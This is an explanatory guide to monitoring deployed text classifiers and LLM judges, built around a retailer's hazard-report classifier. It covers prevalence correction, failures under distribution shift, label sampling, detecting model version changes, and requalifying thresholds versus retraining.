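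The formula divides any error in the assumed rates by $r - f$. For the retailer, $r - f$ is 0.85, so the error grows only slightly. If it were 0.2, a one-point error in the false-positive rate would change estimated prevalence by about five points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, $r - f$ for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one comparison, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

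The correction is least reliable when the category is very rare. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 police reports on Texas road crashes and estimated that about one report in 900 contains one. If the correction had been applied to all the reports, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate would have thrown the count off by about 5,000, nearly as many as the estimated true cases.

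Rafe and Das therefore used a word search to find 6,840 likely reports and applied the correction only to those. Jev confirmed 5,333 of them. To find what the search had missed, they also ran Jev on 499,306 of the other reports, and people checked every one it marked as positive or borderline. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

### Inputs unlike the test

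A test set from the same sources as the training data can hide how badly a classifier handles new kinds of input. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this for small classifiers trained to detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations. The data combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total. Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, in which each classifier trained on part of every dataset and was tested on the rest. In a stricter evaluation, Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing.

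| Underlying model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with a whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The scores fell by about 8 to 17 points. Part of the reason may be that many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognized the source could guess the label. But the drop remained on datasets that contained both. The datasets' official test splits didn't reveal the drop, because they came from the same sources as the training data.

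An LLM that the retailer hasn't fine-tuned can't learn shortcuts from the retailer's own examples, so these figures don't predict how much its score would drop. If the staff fine-tune a model, they can run the same check by holding out all messages about one product group or from one channel, such as phone transcripts.

Thresholds can also fail on new inputs. Brom used English requests to a virtual assistant to choose a threshold at which at least 95% of Jev's automatic answers would be right, then applied it to the same requests in 51 other locales (combinations of language and country). The automatic answers met the 95% target in only eight of those locales.

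Jev's accuracy didn't drop drastically in most of the other locales. In English, 96.2% of its accepted answers were right, only 1.2 points above the promised 95%. The locales that missed 95% were exactly those where accuracy fell by 1.2 points or more. The largest drop was 9.4 points.

Choosing a new threshold in each language helped Laya, the open model. With Learn then Test, Laya met the guarantee in 35 of the 51 locales, but in the typical locale it could decide only 45 requests in 1,000 without a person.

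Ordinary typing errors can have the same effect. Brom added misspellings to the requests, and in some tests also swapped words and removed punctuation and accents. These changes lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. Yet in 9 of 12 such conditions, thresholds chosen on clean text failed to meet the promised 95% in 13% to 81% of the repeated calibration samples. If the retailer's staff correct the spelling in their test messages, they may choose a threshold that fails on real ones.

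A typo can change an answer even when the classifier is highly confident in it. Brom searched for the single most damaging typing error for each of 200 answers from a fine-tuned version of Laya, and 27.5% of the answers changed. Among all the answers that changed after one, two or three errors, the median original probability was 0.9999.

Brom also found that Laya, a classifier fine-tuned to tell real Portuguese news from fake, depended heavily on punctuation. Laya was right 98% of the time on test articles from the same collection as its training data, but its accuracy fell by 34 points when Brom removed only the punctuation. The fake articles in the collection had more exclamation marks, quotation marks and full stops, and an ordinary test split had the same pattern.

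Even a small difference in the data can make a classifier miss a strict accuracy target. On new requests from the same virtual-assistant dataset, the accuracy of a fine-tuned Laya fell from 97.5% to 96.5%. As a result, thresholds that Learn then Test had chosen to guarantee 99% accuracy missed that target in 30% of the calibration samples.

### What can staff estimate without new labels?

The retailer has plenty of new messages but few new labels. It can still calculate several estimates, each of which rests on an assumption:

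| Method | What it estimates | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Label-shift correction | Prevalence, from the flag rate | Recall and the false-positive rate are the same as in the test |
| Agreement between models | Accuracy, from how often three or more classifiers agree | The classifiers make their errors independently |
| Average confidence | Accuracy, from the average probability of the chosen answers | The probabilities are still calibrated on the new messages |

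Average confidence estimated accuracy well across languages in Brom's tests. Jev's expected calibration error was at most 0.030 in every locale, so its average confidence was within three points of its accuracy. That is close enough to detect a large fall in accuracy, but not to check a promise with only 1.2 points to spare. Average confidence was less reliable across subjects, with Jev's calibration error reaching 0.162 on political claims and 0.171 on financial tweets.

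The retailer can also estimate how many hazards there are by adding up the hazard probabilities of all its messages. On the datasets where Jev answered many yes/no questions about each text, this sum would have been about five times the true number of "yes" answers.

Agreement between models is more useful for detecting changes than for estimating accuracy. If two classifiers used to disagree on 4% of messages and now disagree on 8%, the staff should find out why. But two similar language models can keep agreeing while both miss hazard reports about a new product.

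None of these methods can detect a change in what the category means. Suppose the safety team decides that allergic reactions are hazards, but nobody updates the prompt. Each month brings 500 such messages, and the classifier flags 25 of them, which were false positives under the old definition. Recall under the new definition is (1,800 + 25) / 2,500, or 73%. The flag rate is still 6.7%, and the probabilities and the disagreements between models haven't changed either, so the team can find the problem only by labeling messages under the new definition.

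### Labelling a sample in every period

The safety team already opens every flagged message, so the retailer can track precision without extra reviewing. But these reviews don't show which hazards the classifier missed, so a classifier that flags fewer and fewer messages may seem to be improving.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case from their own company, whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. An automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 separate defects. The prevalence correction cannot recover the true defect rate from a flag rate of zero.

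The cause was a mistake in the design of the quality check, which failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The check ignored a language model's notes about suspected bugs, which the model wrote for 125 of the 220 conversations in a later set. Zhang and colleagues discovered the mistake only because people had also read conversations that passed.

The retailer can therefore label a small random sample of unflagged messages each month. In the earlier estimate, most missed hazards were among the 5,000 messages that scored just below the threshold. If staff label 300 messages from that score range, they should find about nine hazards, and if they find 18, the classifier is probably missing more than it used to.

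They should also label 300 messages with low scores. They will usually find no hazards, but if 1% of all the low-scoring messages (883 messages) were hazards, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The 600 labels take three hours and 20 minutes at 20 seconds each.

The people who label the sample shouldn't see the classifier's scores. Rafe and Das hid Jev's probabilities from their labelers and shuffled the reports. The retailer's staff can also mix in some flagged messages, so labelers don't expect every message to be harmless.

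Labels from a language model are risky here, even for tracking a trend. In Chavoshi and colleagues' simulation, label errors lowered a perfect model's measured recall to 53% at 10% prevalence. At 30% prevalence, the same error rate would lower it only to 81%. A manager who saw measured recall rise from 53% to 81% might think the classifier had improved, although only prevalence had changed.

### Detecting a new version of the model

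A hosted model can change even if the messages stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that safety classifiers' thresholds can fail if developers don't adjust them after updating the underlying model.

If the vendor allows it, the retailer should request a fixed version by name. Deußer and colleagues did this with Jev 1.13.0 and intend their stored responses as a reference for comparing later versions.

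The staff can also regularly rerun a fixed set of messages and compare the answers. *TypedBench* reruns 200 items at the start of every session with a hosted model. If the results differ too much from the last accepted run, it doesn't combine results from before and after the change.

Some answers change even without an update. When Sun and colleagues sent Jev identical requests twice, 1.3% of its choices changed. At that rate, a set of 200 would show two or three changes on average, and the chance of seven or more would be below 2%. The retailer could therefore investigate whenever at least seven answers change. A random set of 200 messages would contain only about four hazards, so the staff should instead fill the set with hazards and borderline messages. The set doesn't have to resemble ordinary traffic, because it is meant to detect changes rather than estimate accuracy.

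After an update, the old labels are still valid as long as the definition hasn't changed. The staff can run the whole labelled test set through the new version for a few cents, compare the two versions message by message, and check the threshold again.

### Retrain the model or move the threshold?

When monitoring shows that a classifier has got worse, its owner can retrain it or choose its threshold again using recent labels. Brom compared these options on a fine-tuned version of Laya, which had to keep at least 95% of its automatic answers correct.

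Each simulated stream had 9,000 requests, with a change somewhere between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. In some streams, new topics appeared that Laya hadn't seen in training. In others, two pairs of categories swapped labels, or the language changed from Portuguese to English. Labels came from the requests that Laya passed to a person and from a random 5% of its automatic answers. Brom then checked accuracy in every block of 500 requests after the change:

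| Response | Blocks below 95% after new topics | Blocks below 95% after swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain when the labels show a broken promise | 86% | 93% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Re-estimate accuracy at each level of confidence | 57% | 38% |
| Requalify the threshold in every block | 37% | 21% |

Requalifying the threshold worked much better than retraining. The system that retrained only when the labels showed a problem reacted too slowly because it had only about 25 randomly checked answers per block. It typically started retraining 1,924 requests after new topics appeared.

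However, requalification keeps errors out of the automatic decisions by sending more requests to people, not by repairing the classifier. After the labels were swapped, people had to label 572 of every 1,000 requests with requalification, compared with 133 for the system that retrained when it detected a problem. Requalification still did better overall when one wrong automatic answer counted as much as ten reviews.

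The switch from Portuguese to English barely affected Laya's accuracy. When Brom did nothing, only 3% of the later blocks fell below 95%. Retraining every 3,000 requests raised that share to 26%, so retraining on a fixed schedule can do harm when nothing is wrong.

These results are a reason to try requalification first, but they are weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. Before the experiment, Brom had registered a different comparison, between the two ways of retraining. Requalification had also ranked last in the shorter streams used to tune the methods. In a later test, re-estimating accuracy at each level of confidence did about as well as requalification once it gave less weight to old labels, with 26% of blocks below 95% after new topics and 22% after swapped labels.

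The retailer can recheck the threshold for its support teams often, since almost every labelled message helps. For hazards, finding the 59 examples needed to claim 95% recall would mean reading about 2,950 random messages, which would take 16 hours. The retailer may prefer to recheck the hazard threshold every few months and after any alarm.

If the retailer uses a hosted model, it may not be able to retrain the model, but it can rewrite the prompt, for example to add allergic reactions. Changing the threshold wouldn't be enough, because a new threshold can't make the classifier follow a definition that the prompt doesn't contain. The staff then have to relabel the old test messages that the new definition affects and test the new prompt before they use it.
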